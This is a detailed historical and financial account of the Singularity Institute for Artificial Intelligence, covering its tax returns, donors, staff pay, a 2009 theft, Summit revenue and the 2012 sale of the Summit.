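# The Singularity Institute's yearly reports and tax filings, 2002–2012

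## The Singularity Institute and its public records

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American non-profit organisation that aimed to create machines more intelligent than people and to make sure they were safe. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Eliezer Yudkowsky incorporated it in Georgia on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. In April 2001 it obtained tax-exempt status as a public charity, which lets American donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. Yudkowsky's announcement, which survives as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave the institute's long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, by building a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself.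 On 30 January 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought the institute's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, and the institute had agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion between the two, as MIRI (2013) explained. Older documents call it SIAI or SI, though MIRI has since put the new name on many of them, including in their titles.

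The institute's stated aim changed during those years. According to Timelines, its tax returns from 2000 to 2006 gave its "primary exempt purpose" as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having goals that are reliably good for humanity. From 2007 the entry listed fostering a research community alongside building safe AI. From 2010 it began with developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI and ended with a much broader aim, to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". A donor in 2002 was funding an attempt to build an AI, but by 2010 the official purpose was broad enough to cover conferences, courses and much else.

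### What a Form 990 contains

Form 990 is the yearly information return that most tax-exempt organisations in the United States file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Both the IRS and the organisation must make the completed form available to the public. The IRS redesigned the form for the 2008 tax year. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990* (2010) cover the version the institute was using towards the end of the period. That version has twelve parts, about half of which matter to a reader tracking an organisation's finances and programmes.

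Part I summarises the organisation's mission and its results for the current and previous years. Part III describes its programme accomplishments, with the related costs and income. Part VI, added in the 2008 redesign, covers governance. It includes a question about material diversions of assets, which became relevant to the institute in 2009, when it discovered a theft. Part VII lists directors, officers and the best-paid staff and contractors, with their pay. The financial statements begin with Part VIII, which separates contributions, programme service revenue (for the institute, mainly Summit tickets and sponsorship) and investment income. Part IX breaks down the year's spending by kind, such as salaries or travel, and by function, which is programmes, management or fundraising. Part X is the balance sheet, which shows assets, liabilities and the difference between them, called net assets.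 In 2010 the IRS added a part in which the filer reconciles the year's opening and closing net assets.

The returns understate the resources the institute had to work with, because filers may not count donated services, donated advertising space or the free use of facilities as revenue in Part VIII, even where ordinary accounting rules would allow it. Volunteers did a fair amount of the institute's work. Google was also giving it free advertising, worth $40,000 a month by the end of 2011 according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012). A full year at that rate comes to $480,000 at face value, compared with contributions of $1,006,055 for 2012 in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of non-profit returns. The advertising was probably worth less than its face value to the institute, which would hardly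 have spent that much of its own money on advertising. The public copies of the returns can also omit donors' names, which the law lets a charity withhold.

The organisation completes its own tax return, sometimes with a paid preparer, and an officer signs it. The form has a question about whether an accountant compiled, reviewed or audited the accounts. In a compilation, the accountant only arranges the management's figures into statements. A review adds enquiries and plausibility checks, and an audit tests the figures against evidence such as bank records. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has accountants' reviews for 2012 to 2015 and audits from 2016, but neither for any earlier year. In mid-2012 the institute was not ready for an audit. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), wrote in *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* that it first needed a professional bookkeeper to clean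 up its internal processes, and that he was interviewing candidates. The public figures for 2002–2011 are therefore the institute's own, given to an authority that can penalise false statements but does not routinely check them.

### The short form, and the odd year 2008

Smaller organisations may file Form 990-EZ instead. The IRS's *Short Form Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2008) is four pages long, compared with eleven for the core of the full form. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-EZ* (2008) divide it into six parts, which cover the essentials: revenue and expenses, a balance sheet, programme accomplishments, and a list of officers with their pay. Most of what the short form omits would help readers check this information. It has no statement splitting each kind of expense between programmes, management and fundraising, no governance part, and no part on the accountant's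 role. It also gives less information about staff who were not officers. For 2008 the IRS raised the pay level at which a short-form filer had to list its best-paid employees from $50,000 to $100,000, which few if any of the institute's ordinary employees can have reached.

The institute used both the full and the short form. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a donor's reading of the returns, lists the type for each year to 2009, and ProPublica has figures from the full form for 2010 onward. An organisation could use the short form only if it was under both of the limits below, which come from the IRS instructions for 2007, 2008 and 2010.

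| Tax year | Form the institute filed | Limit on gross receipts | Limit on year-end assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2004 | 990-EZ | — | — |
| 2005–2006 | 990 | — | — |
| 2007 | 990 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| 2008 | 990-EZ | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 2009 | 990 | $500,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 2010–2012 | 990 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Gross receipts are everything an organisation takes in during the year, before subtracting costs. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2007), the institute had to file the full Form 990 for 2007, because three large donors alone gave it $323,000 that year by Reinhart's count. A year later the receipts limit for the shorter Form 990-EZ was ten times as high. The IRS had just introduced a longer and more demanding Form 990, and it let small and medium-sized organisations delay using the new form while they learned it. It then lowered the limits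 in two steps.

That very likely explains why a growing organisation went back to the short form for a single year. Its total revenue in 2010, after two more years of growth, was $914,898, so its 2008 receipts were almost certainly under $1 million. The higher limit allowed the short form but did not require it, and the institute does not seem to have given a reason for choosing it. The timing is unfortunate for readers, since 2008 is also the only year between 2002 and 2009 in which Reinhart found the institute spending more than it took in. From 2010 the institute had to file the full form, because its revenue was several times the $200,000 limit.

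### Where to find the returns

MIRI's transparency page links to a return for every year from 2000 to 2022. ProPublica's list begins with 2001. For 2001–2009 it has only copies of the documents; from 2010 it also has extracted figures, such as total revenue, contributions, executive pay and net assets. Those figures make it easier to compare years, but they omit other information in the returns, such as the accomplishments in Part III.

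Until the institute put its tax returns online in 2012, readers had to get them from GuideStar or the Foundation Center, which collect records on American charities. Reinhart did so in 2011 and copied the numbers into a spreadsheet, the source of most figures in circulation for 2002–2009. The spreadsheet has no data for 2000 or 2001. He also noted years in which the balance on a return did not match his own calculation, so a discrepancy in the early figures may come from the original filing or from the copying.

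The returns were also slow to appear. According to MIRI's report for December 2011, the institute finished its 2010 return that month and sent it to Reinhart to add to his examination. The latest accounts available to a supporter deciding whether to give in the autumn of 2011 were therefore those for 2009.

### The first annual report

The Singularity Institute seems never to have published an annual report covering both its work and its accounts between 2002 and 2012, although it started one. In December 2011 Muehlhauser, executive director since November, and Michael Anissimov, the media director, began work on its design and content. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) lists "continued work on our first annual report" among the minor items at the end. The word "first" implies that the institute had produced none in its first eleven years.

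The project is absent from the *Progress Report, February 2012* but reappears in the *Progress Report, April 2012*, which lists Anissimov as working on the annual report, a new website and a new newsletter design. The *Progress Report, May 2012* repeats the entry almost word for word. The website and the newsletter both came out that summer. MIRI (2012), the first of the new monthly newsletters, lists eleven achievements since August 2011, including the redesigned site and the publication of the tax returns, but no annual report. Neither MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) nor Muehlhauser's goal-by-goal review of the same summer mentions one.

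No published copy has been found. The earliest item under "Reports" on the transparency page is the accountant's review for 2012. Perhaps the staff dropped the idea once the new website and the monthly updates covered much of the same material, but that is a guess.

### What the institute published instead

Supporters had to piece the story together from several kinds of document, written for different purposes.

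Newsletters are the oldest kind. *The SIAI Voice* announced the appointment of an executive director, Tyler Emerson, in 2004, and the monthly series began in July 2012. For 2009, the institute had a web page of recent accomplishments. Reinhart relied on it for that year, and in 2011 he was still waiting for a list covering 2010. Fundraising letters served some of the same purpose. The institute ran matching drives, in which large donors match other people's gifts up to a limit. The limit was $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06, $125,000 in the winter of 2010–11 and $150,000 in July 2012. Such an appeal is a natural place to tell donors what their last gifts paid for, but it is unlikely to mention failures. The July 2012 newsletter lists eleven achievements directly below an invitation to donate.

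The strategic plan of August 2011 is more useful than one might expect, because its numbered goals let later readers check the institute's claims. Muehlhauser reviewed the plan a year later, during another fundraising drive, and conceded that the institute had done little to estimate the level of AI risk or to reach the general public. The July newsletter's list cites the same plan section by section but includes neither admission.

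The institute also published monthly progress reports, beginning with December 2011. Muehlhauser opened the series with an apology: "We haven't done a good job of communicating our progress to our supporters." The reports list who wrote which article, who joined the board, and which volunteers had been busiest. They give few costs, one of which is a $20,000 grant to the philosopher Rachael Briggs in the February 2012 report. The tax returns give yearly totals but little about what any one piece of work cost, a gap that an annual report might have closed.

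### Old texts under a new name

Many of these documents have changed since the institute published them, which matters to anyone quoting them. The archived July 2012 newsletter now opens with "Friends of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", although no organisation of that name existed until six months later. It ends with a contact address at intelligence.org, a domain the institute moved to only in February 2013, as MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announced. Some references to the old name remain. The same newsletter still lists Anissimov as "SI Media Director", and the December 2011 progress report has the hybrid "Machine Intelligence Research Institute (SI)".

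Text on other sites has changed too. Reinhart's 2011 examination now cites a list of donors at intelligence.org, while a comment beneath it still gives an address at singinst.org, the institute's original domain. For comparison, the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) survives in a copy that a reader forwarded to several discussion groups at the time. It addresses "friends of the Singularity Institute" and uses singularity.org, the institute's domain in its last months under its old name.

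The name on a page therefore does not reliably show the page's date, and a search for the old name will miss documents that once carried it. In tax databases, it is safer to search by employer identification number, which stays the same when an organization changes its name. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, lists the number as 58-2565917.

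## The tax returns for 2002–2008

In the spring of 2004, the Singularity Institute was trying to raise enough money to keep one researcher working. By January 2008, it had more than half a million dollars and a staff of nine.

Yearly totals are harder to find. The table below has the few figures that Reinhart gives in his text, plus a balance from an internal planning draft of January 2008 and an estimate for the end of that year. The figures from the returns depend on his reading of them. A dash marks a missing figure, which should be in the original returns.

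| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Year-end balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | — | — | — |
| 2003 | — | — | — |
| 2004 | — | — | $32,445.76 as filed (possibly the year's surplus instead) |
| 2005 | — | about $72,000 on programmes; total — | $165,284, or $95,105 going by the 2006 return |
| 2006 | — | — | — |
| 2007 | at least $323,000 | at least $101,577 | about $569,000, from the January 2008 draft |
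| 2008 | less than expenses | more than revenue | roughly $170,000 to $288,000 (estimate) |

The Singularity Institute's revenue in 2007 was at least the total given by three large donors, and its expenses were at least the cost of that year's Singularity Summit.

### Research grants and small gifts

In its first years the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. From 2006 it reported all pay for its main officers as salary. Reinhart dates the grants to 2002–2004 in one place and 2002–2005 in another, so it is slightly uncertain how Yudkowsky was paid in 2005. An earlier version of Reinhart's analysis, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), quotes the stated purpose of the grants, which was to fund work "of unique relevance and value to the Singularity", to AI or to Friendly AI.

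The returns also contain a note that no public funds went into these grants, because Yudkowsky was an officer of the institute. This is puzzling, since the institute was asking the public to help pay him in 2004. Reinhart does not explain the note. It may refer to government money, or the grants may have come from a founder while public gifts covered something else.

The appeal shows how small the institute was. Emerson (2004), in the institute's first newsletter, *The SIAI Voice*, asked for large donors to back a $10,000 matching drive. The drive could raise $20,000 in all, to pay Yudkowsky "a subsistence salary" while he worked on the theory of Friendly AI. The 90-day drive would start only once the institute had secured the matching money. By mid-May one donor, Jason Joachim, had pledged $2,000, which left $8,000 to find.

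The newsletter also lists the gifts for March and April. Edwin Evans gave $7,000, Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200, and two other people gave $200 each. Five regular donors gave a total of $280 a month, with three of them giving $10 each. If all five paid in both months, the listed gifts came to $9,160, about three-quarters of it from Evans. He later became one of the institute's biggest supporters, and MIRI now lists him among the people and organisations that have given at least $500,000.

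Emerson had been executive director since 4 March 2004. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky had written to supporters almost a year earlier that the institute needed one. Emerson's job included both management and fundraising. In April Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for the previous two years, became advocacy director. Two people now worked largely on finding supporters for a research programme that depended on Yudkowsky alone.

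### Larger donors from 2006

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match gifts up to $100,000, ten times the limit of the 2004 drive. Timelines records that the drive had reached the full amount when it closed on 19 February 2006. Thiel had joined the institute's board of advisers six days earlier.

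Reinhart found that contributions rose sharply in 2006 and stayed higher, which he attributed to new large donors. The first Singularity Summit, which the institute organised with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, took place at Stanford University in May 2006. It may have helped bring in later gifts, but it came three months after the matching drive ended, so it cannot explain the start of the increase. Reinhart could not find the size of Thiel's 2006 gift in the returns, so he got it from the institute.

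The figures for 2007 are better because the 2009 return lists large gifts from several earlier years. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Together they gave $323,000, most of the institute's contributions that year. The institute had much more money than in 2004, but it still depended on a handful of donors, and losing any one of them could have left it seriously short of money.

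Some of the new money went on pay. Total pay for officers jumped in 2006, then fell in the following years although contributions kept rising. But Yudkowsky's salary rose 20% in 2008, so the other officers' combined pay must have fallen. Reinhart warned that his pay chart did not account for how long each officer had served, and a post that was vacant for part of a year would look like a pay cut.

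Reinhart does not give Yudkowsky's 2008 salary in his text, but *SIAI Fundraising* says it rose by a further 7.8% in 2009. The 2009 return shows $95,550, which implies about $88,600 for 2008. Yudkowsky objected that he had received no real rise in 2009 and that the payroll company had wrongly included his January 2010 pay in that year. Removing one month in thirteen from the 2009 figure gives $88,200. Before the 20% increase, he would have been earning about $74,000. Only a few years earlier, the institute had been asking for help with a subsistence salary, though it was now also paying him to live in one of the most expensive parts of the country.

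### The price of the Summit

The second Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, cost $101,577. The institute spread this amount over several parts of its return, so a reader cannot find it by looking at programme expenses alone.

The Summit already charged for tickets in 2007, although Reinhart wrote that it was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and accept sponsors. A month before the 2007 event, Emerson (2007) advertised tickets for $50 in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. Reinhart's reading of the tax returns also supports the earlier date. He found that the institute first reported programme service revenue in 2007 and that all of it came from the Summit. Sponsorship may still have been new in 2008.

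The institute deliberately set a low ticket price for the 2007 Summit. The $50 covered both days, two lunches and a reception, and Emerson wrote that an event of this kind would normally cost hundreds of dollars to attend. Ticket sales alone would have covered the conference's costs only if more than 2,000 people had paid that price, and the institute's donors had to cover any shortfall. Costs rose in later years, but so did income from tickets and sponsors, and by 2009 Reinhart judged that the Summit was roughly breaking even.

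### The January 2008 draft and that year's deficit

An internal planning draft dated 9 January 2008 lists a balance of $568,842 and budgets $391,000 for gross expenses. The institute could therefore have operated for about seventeen months without raising more money.

| Budget heading | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $188,000 | 48% |
| Administration | $78,000 | 20% |
| Outreach | $75,000 | 19% |
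| Operations | $49,800 | 13% |

The four items total $390,800, which the draft rounds up. The research projects were fellowships and OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. OpenCog was the work of Ben Goertzel, who had become the institute's director of research in 2007. Outreach included the Summit, a dinner and a blog.

The draft lists nine staff: Emerson, Goertzel, Yudkowsky, a chief administrative officer, and directors of open-source projects, outreach, partnerships, venture development and strategy. The budget could not have paid all nine a full-time professional salary. Even if it had all gone on pay, the average would have been about $43,000, roughly half of what Yudkowsky was earning. Several were presumably part-time or unpaid, so the headcount makes the institute look bigger than it was.

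The budget also looks too small for the plans. It allowed $75,000 for outreach, less than the 2007 Summit had cost, and the institute intended to hold another Summit. The planners may have subtracted expected ticket income, although the draft calls its total "gross", or put part of the Summit under operations. The draft was version 0.1 and some sections were still blank, so it is weak evidence of what the institute later spent.

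Spending exceeded revenue in 2008. Reinhart thought the institute was using up a surplus from 2007, and the large January balance fits that explanation. The institute also had more to pay for. According to Timelines, it gave OpenCog a founding grant, started a summer intern programme and held the Summit in San Jose in October. Google's Summer of Code, which funds students to work on open-source software, supported eleven interns on OpenCog, so the institute did not pay for the whole project.

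Reinhart's text does not give the size of the deficit, but later figures put limits on it. ProPublica shows net assets of $439,831 at the end of 2010 after a surplus of $270,229, so the institute started 2010 with about $169,600. It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. Reinhart found that its revenue otherwise exceeded its spending that year, but not by enough to cover the loss. The balance at the end of 2008 must therefore have been between about $170,000 and $288,000.

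Together with the January balance, this implies that the institute's funds fell by at least $280,000 during 2008. If contributions that year at least matched the $323,000 from the three big donors of 2007, as Reinhart's account of steady growth suggests, the institute spent more than $600,000, over 50% more than the draft budget. The budget was rough enough for that to be possible. The January balance could also have included something the returns did not count, such as unpaid pledges. The 2007 return's closing balance would show which explanation is more likely.

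### Two balances that do not match

Two of the mismatched balances that Reinhart noted date from before 2009. One is a trivial difference at the end of 2004, when the institute reported a balance of $32,445.76 and he expected $32,450.41. The 2005 return opened with the amount he expected, so he attributed the difference to a typing mistake.

Reinhart's note on it also contains a mistake. He gives the gap between the two figures as $4.86, both here and in *SIAI Fundraising*, but they differ by $4.65. Either the gap or at least one of the figures must be wrong, most likely because of a copying error.

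It is also unclear whether the $32,445.76 is the institute's balance at the end of 2004 or its surplus for that year. Reinhart calls it the year-end balance and says that it comes from line 18 of the short form. On the IRS's *Form 990-EZ* (2007), line 18 is the surplus or deficit for the year, and the closing balance is on line 21. If the 2004 form had the same layout, Reinhart either wrote down the wrong line number or mistook the surplus for the balance. If the figure is the surplus, the institute would have ended 2004 with more than $32,445.76, since it had also run surpluses in 2002 and 2003.

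The other discrepancy, $70,179, is large enough to matter. The 2006 return opened with $95,105, while Reinhart expected $165,284. The opening balance should equal the previous year's closing balance. The IRS prints that rule on the short form, which has a separate line where filers report any other change in net assets and attach an explanation. The institute was filing the full form by then, but a reader would expect the two balances to agree there too.

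In Part III of its 2005 return, the institute put the cost of its programmes at about $72,000. Reinhart thought it had not included all of this in the expenses in Part II. That would have made the balance at the end of 2005 too high by a similar amount, and the institute would then have started 2006 from the correct, lower figure. He added that the money was not missing, because the balances on later returns were what he expected.

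This is plausible, but nobody seems to have confirmed it. In *SIAI Fundraising*, Reinhart put a question mark after "Filing Error 2" and asked someone else to verify it. He dropped the question mark and the request from the final version without reporting that anyone had done so. The closest thing to a check is a comment from Gwern, the pseudonymous writer whose suggestion had prompted the analysis. Gwern, relying on earlier "quick readings" of the returns, saw only one error in the draft, which concerned Yudkowsky's pay. That error came from the same part of the form as the suspected filing error. Reinhart had mistaken a programme cost in Part III of the 2009 return for an extra payment to Yudkowsky, who corrected him.

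The amounts do not match exactly either, since leaving out the whole $72,000 would have produced a gap $1,821 larger than the actual one. The partial omission that Reinhart proposes is hard to confirm or rule out, because leaving out part of the sum could produce almost any smaller gap. Thiel's matching drive ran past the end of 2005, so the institute might instead have counted some gifts in 2005 and later moved them to 2006. It might also have filed a corrected 2005 return that is missing from ProPublica, which warns that its listings may not include amended returns. The later balances show that the institute continued from the lower figure, but not why the figure changed.

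Comparing Part II with Part III of the 2005 return would show directly whether the expenses in Part II include the $72,000. If the institute began 2005 with about $32,450, its surplus for the year was either about $133,000 or about $63,000, depending on the answer.

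## The tax returns for 2009–2012

The Singularity Institute started 2009 with somewhere between $170,000 and $288,000 and ended 2012 with $752,290. Over those four years it reported a theft, more than doubled the gifts it received each year, and sold its best-known programme.

The figures for 2010 to 2012 below come from ProPublica. The 2009 figures are amounts that readers of the return quoted online, except for the total. Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, emailed that total to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors.

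| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $432,139 | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 |
| Programme service revenue | $194,686 | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 |
| Sales of assets | — | $0 | $0 | $332,324 |
| Total revenue | $631,794 (gross receipts) | $914,898 | $946,356 | $1,633,946 |
| Expenses | $513,000 to $632,000, without the theft (estimate) | $644,669 | $955,744 | $1,314,099 |
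| Surplus or deficit | — | $270,229 | −$9,388 | $319,847 |
| Net assets at year end | about $169,600 (calculated) | $439,831 | $430,443 | $752,290 |
| Officers' pay | at least $147,633 | $201,200 | $293,547 | $239,592 |
| Other salaries and wages | — | $0 | $27,083 | $188,729 |

Gifts and conference income for 2009 totaled $4,969 less than gross receipts. Interest and commission from Amazon links, which Reinhart found under "other" revenue, could easily account for the difference. The expense estimate assumes that receipts and revenue were the same and that the year's surplus before the theft was smaller than the amount stolen.

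### The theft

The institute reported that a contractor had misappropriated $118,803. Police arrested a suspect that December on charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy. An early arrest report put the loss at $51,000, perhaps because the institute had not yet found all the missing money, or because police began with the transactions they could already document. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, emailed supporters that month to say that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of that trust, and that the pending legal action limited what he could tell them.

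The loss came to 19% of the year's receipts. The Tax Adviser, an accounting magazine, explains that the full Form 990 treats a theft as a "significant diversion" of assets if it exceeds the lowest of $250,000, 5% of gross receipts and 5% of total assets. Five per cent of the institute's receipts was $31,590, so even the $51,000 in the arrest report would have counted. The institute may have been among the 285 organisations that the IRS reviewed in 2012 to see whether weak governance had contributed to significant diversions they had reported for 2009.

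The Institute's controls had been weak. The contractor's job required access to the accounts, and nobody was watching closely enough. By the spring of 2011, only the president and the chief operating officer were thought to have that access. Comments beneath Reinhart's examination describe other changes. Board members could now view the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed transactions at their monthly meetings. The board had mostly turned over and now consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. Large donors have good reason to watch the money, but Vassar could still spend it while sitting on the board that checked the spending.

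According to the same comments, the institute pressed criminal charges instead of suing because it wanted to deter others. Reinhart wrote that it was seeking restitution, which a criminal court can also order. In the spring of 2011 the case was still in court and the institute had recovered little of the money. It does not seem to have published the outcome. ProPublica shows no "other revenue", where a repayment would most naturally appear, for 2010, 2011 or 2012. The institute had therefore probably recovered little or nothing by the end of 2012, unless it recorded repayments elsewhere, for example as a reduction in expenses.

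### Yudkowsky's salary and other pay

The 2009 return lists $95,550 for Yudkowsky and $52,083 for Vassar. Yudkowsky said that Paychex, the payroll company, mistakenly paid his January 2010 salary on 31 December 2009 instead of 1 January. The form reports what people received during the calendar year, so the early payment added a month's salary to his 2009 figure. A colleague later confirmed his account, recalling conversations with Willey.

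Reinhart noted that this can be tested, because the 2010 return should show one month's pay too little. At a normal salary of $88,200, the remaining eleven months would come to $80,850. Staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Yudkowsky made $80,000 a year. That is close to $80,850, but his normal salary may simply have been lower than $88,200. Yudkowsky thought that about $84,000 sounded right for 2009. ProPublica gives only a total for officers' pay in 2010, so checking this requires the list of individual salaries in the original return.

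Vassar's figure is exactly ten months of a $62,500 salary, and staff gave his pay in 2011 as $60,000, so he may have been on the payroll for only part of 2009. It also equals a $50,000 salary plus an extra half-month's pay, which would suggest that the payroll company paid him early too.

Officers' pay rose by 46% in 2011, after earlier reductions that Reinhart had praised because the institute was expanding its programmes at the same time. It fell in 2012, after Vassar had left to help found a medical company, but other wages rose by much more than officers' pay fell. Total pay rose from $201,200 in 2010 to $320,630 in 2011 and $428,321 in 2012.

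Even these totals may leave out some people who worked for the institute. Staff told Karnofsky that Anna Salamon, a researcher, earned $36,000 as a full-time employee, yet the 2010 return lists wages only for officers. The institute may have paid her as a contractor or included her pay in the cost of a programme.

### The estimates given to GiveWell

In February 2011, several of the institute's staff told Karnofsky that it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The 2010 return, which the institute finished ten months later, shows $644,669 in expenses and $914,898 in revenue, both much higher than the staff's figures.

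The spending figure makes sense if the staff left out the Singularity Summit. They mentioned the conference separately and called it slightly "revenue-positive", so it probably cost a little less than the $158,891 it brought in. Subtracting that amount from the year's expenses leaves about $486,000.

Leaving out the Summit does not fully explain the income figure, because contributions alone came to $756,002, which is $56,000 above the top of the range. The staff were describing the twelve months to February 2011, so one or two large gifts in early 2010 could account for the difference, or the staff may have guessed low. Willey wrote afterwards that receipts had been $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010. Karnofsky did not correct the other figures, because the two sides had agreed to publish them as rough estimates.

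The low estimate made the institute look more dependent on Thiel than it was. His $250,000 was between 36% and 50% of the income that staff described, but would be 27% of the revenue on the 2010 return. Staff also said that a "slight surplus" was good to have for unexpected opportunities, and the surplus for 2010 was 30% of revenue.

Karnofsky's notes also include costs that are hard to find in a tax return. The Visiting Fellows programme, which housed students and volunteers while they worked on the institute's projects, cost about $15,000 a month. All of them received room and board, and three also received $1,500 a month each. That left roughly $10,500 a month for housing, food and other expenses. A full year would have cost about $180,000, compared with about $226,000 for the four full-time salaries in the notes.

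The staff said the programme had almost paid for itself in donations. Checking that would require knowing which donors gave because of it. The programme in that form ended in March 2011, and a "Rationality Bootcamp" followed in the summer. The $15,000 a month figure is therefore a poor guide to the rest of that year.

### Summit income

Programme service revenue fell by 18% in 2010, to $158,891. Reinhart nevertheless called 2010 the first year the Summit made a surplus, and understood that the 2010 Summit had been the largest so far. He was writing before the 2010 return was available, so he presumably had this from the institute. If he was right, the organisers may have cut costs. One person who knew the 2010 event recalled that they served food and coffee at a nearby bakery restaurant to avoid the hotel's more expensive catering. Alternatively, some sponsors' money may have moved from programme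 revenue to contributions.

The 2011 figure is harder to reconcile with what the institute told supporters. That December it announced that the October Summit had raised over $300,000. About a third came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, a third from other donors during or just after the event, and a third from tickets. The gifts would be reported as contributions, and made up roughly 30% of the contributions for the year. That leaves about $100,000 from tickets, but the return lists $282,134 in programme service revenue. The other $180,000 may have come from sponsorship and fees from other programmes, or the institute may have announced only the ticket money left after it paid for the conference.

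### The bank balance in December 2011

In the same announcement, dated 11 December, the institute reported roughly $500,000 in the bank and annual payroll costs of about $350,000. According to ProPublica, its total assets at the end of the month were $439,304. Its debts were only $8,861, so they explain almost none of the gap.

Timing explains it better, since at its average rate for 2011 the institute would have spent about $52,000 in the last twenty days of the year. December is usually a good month for gifts, but that year's $100,000 fundraiser began slowly. A late December discussion on Less Wrong, the website the institute had founded, describes it as only 20% filled. "Roughly $500,000" could also have been a generous rounding.

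The payroll figure fits the return well. Salaries for 2011 were $320,630, or about $345,000 with the employer's 7.65% share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. The match is partly coincidental, because the institute was describing its staff of seven at the time, while the return covers a year in which Vassar left.

According to the announcement, the institute also had almost enough money to get through 2012 without adding researchers. But payroll was only about a third of its expenses. If the Summit paid for itself, everything else cost about $674,000 in 2011. At that rate, $500,000 would have lasted nine months. The institute actually spent $1,314,099 in 2012.

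### The sale of the Summit

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit. The deal also included the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org domain, and the institute was to continue co-producing the conference in some later years. Neither party announced a price.

The 2012 return reports a gain of $332,324 from sales of assets, after subtracting what the assets had cost. This almost certainly came from selling the Summit, although the extracted figures do not name the asset or the buyer. The line also covers shares and other investments, but the institute had only $439,304 in assets a year earlier and earned $11 in investment income in 2011, so it had no portfolio that could have produced such a gain. The institute had built up the Summit itself, so the conference would have had little or no recorded cost, and nearly all of the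 sale price would count as gain.

The accountant's review for 2012, the first that MIRI lists, is the best place to confirm the link. It might also explain the $365,806 on the same line of the 2013 return. That could be a second payment for the Summit, but the line shows a loss of $129,329 in 2014, so by then the institute was also selling other things.

Muehlhauser said in the buyer's press release that the money would help the institute expand its technical research and that it wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. In its December newsletter, the Singularity Institute wrote that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not support daily operations. The institute therefore still had to raise money for its running costs. In the same newsletter, it asked for gifts towards a $115,000 matching drive that ended on 5 January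 2013, so the drive's income may be split between two tax returns.

Selling the Summit was probably a good deal financially. The conference brought in almost $300,000 a year, but the institute spent most of that on running it and would have needed many years of small surpluses to match the $332,324 it made from the sale. Without the sale, the 2012 return would have shown a deficit of $12,477, slightly larger than the 2011 deficit.

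The sale also strengthened the institute's reserves. Reinhart had advised it to save enough for a year of operations, and its net assets at the end of 2012 were more than the $702,093 it spent in 2013. But if it put the whole $332,324 into the research fund, it had only about $420,000 for everything else, around seven months of spending.

### The cost of launching the Center for Applied Rationality

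By December 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason and decide better, had separated from the institute and was planning its own fundraiser. The institute does not seem to have published what the launch cost. Any grant to the new organisation should appear in the 2012 return, but staff time and workshop expenses from before the separation would be mixed in with the institute's other costs.

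The yearly totals give only a rough sense of the scale. Expenses rose by $358,355 in 2012, including $107,691 in higher pay. They fell by $612,006 in 2013, when the Institute no longer ran the Summit or the rationality training. If the Summit had cost about as much as it earned, about $317,000 of that fall came from elsewhere. The Center may account for much of this amount, but so may other projects that ended in 2012. New research spending in 2013 would also have offset some of the savings.

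### A $2,000 difference

The institute ended 2011 with net assets of $430,443 and had a surplus of $319,847 in 2012. These add up to $750,290, but the 2012 return lists year-end net assets of $752,290, which is $2,000 more. The same calculation for 2011 matches the reported figure exactly.

The $2,000 difference may be a correction to the institute's opening balance, perhaps made after the accountant's review or the bookkeeping clean-up that Muehlhauser had planned that summer. The following year also has a gap, of $5,609, which makes small adjustments more likely than a one-off error. Although the two amounts differ by a single digit, a typing mistake in the net assets line alone cannot be the cause, because the return's total assets of $758,388 minus liabilities of $6,098 also give $752,290. The reconciliation of net assets in the original return should show the reason.

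## What the institute said it had achieved, and how outsiders judged it

The tax returns show what the Singularity Institute spent but not what donors got for it, so supporters relied mostly on the institute's own claims. Many of these described activities, such as holding a conference, or outputs, such as papers, which are fairly easy to confirm. But donors were paying to lower the risk of disaster from AI, and nobody could measure that effect directly. The nearest substitutes for a direct measurement were signs that other people had read, cited or acted on the institute's work.

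### Early claims

In May 2004 Emerson told supporters that the institute's design for a seed AI was "close to completion". The institute meant to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, a machine that can reason across many subjects as people do. Its development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. The theory of how to make the machine Friendly still needed much work, and the institute would not start building until it had proof that the result would be good for humanity.

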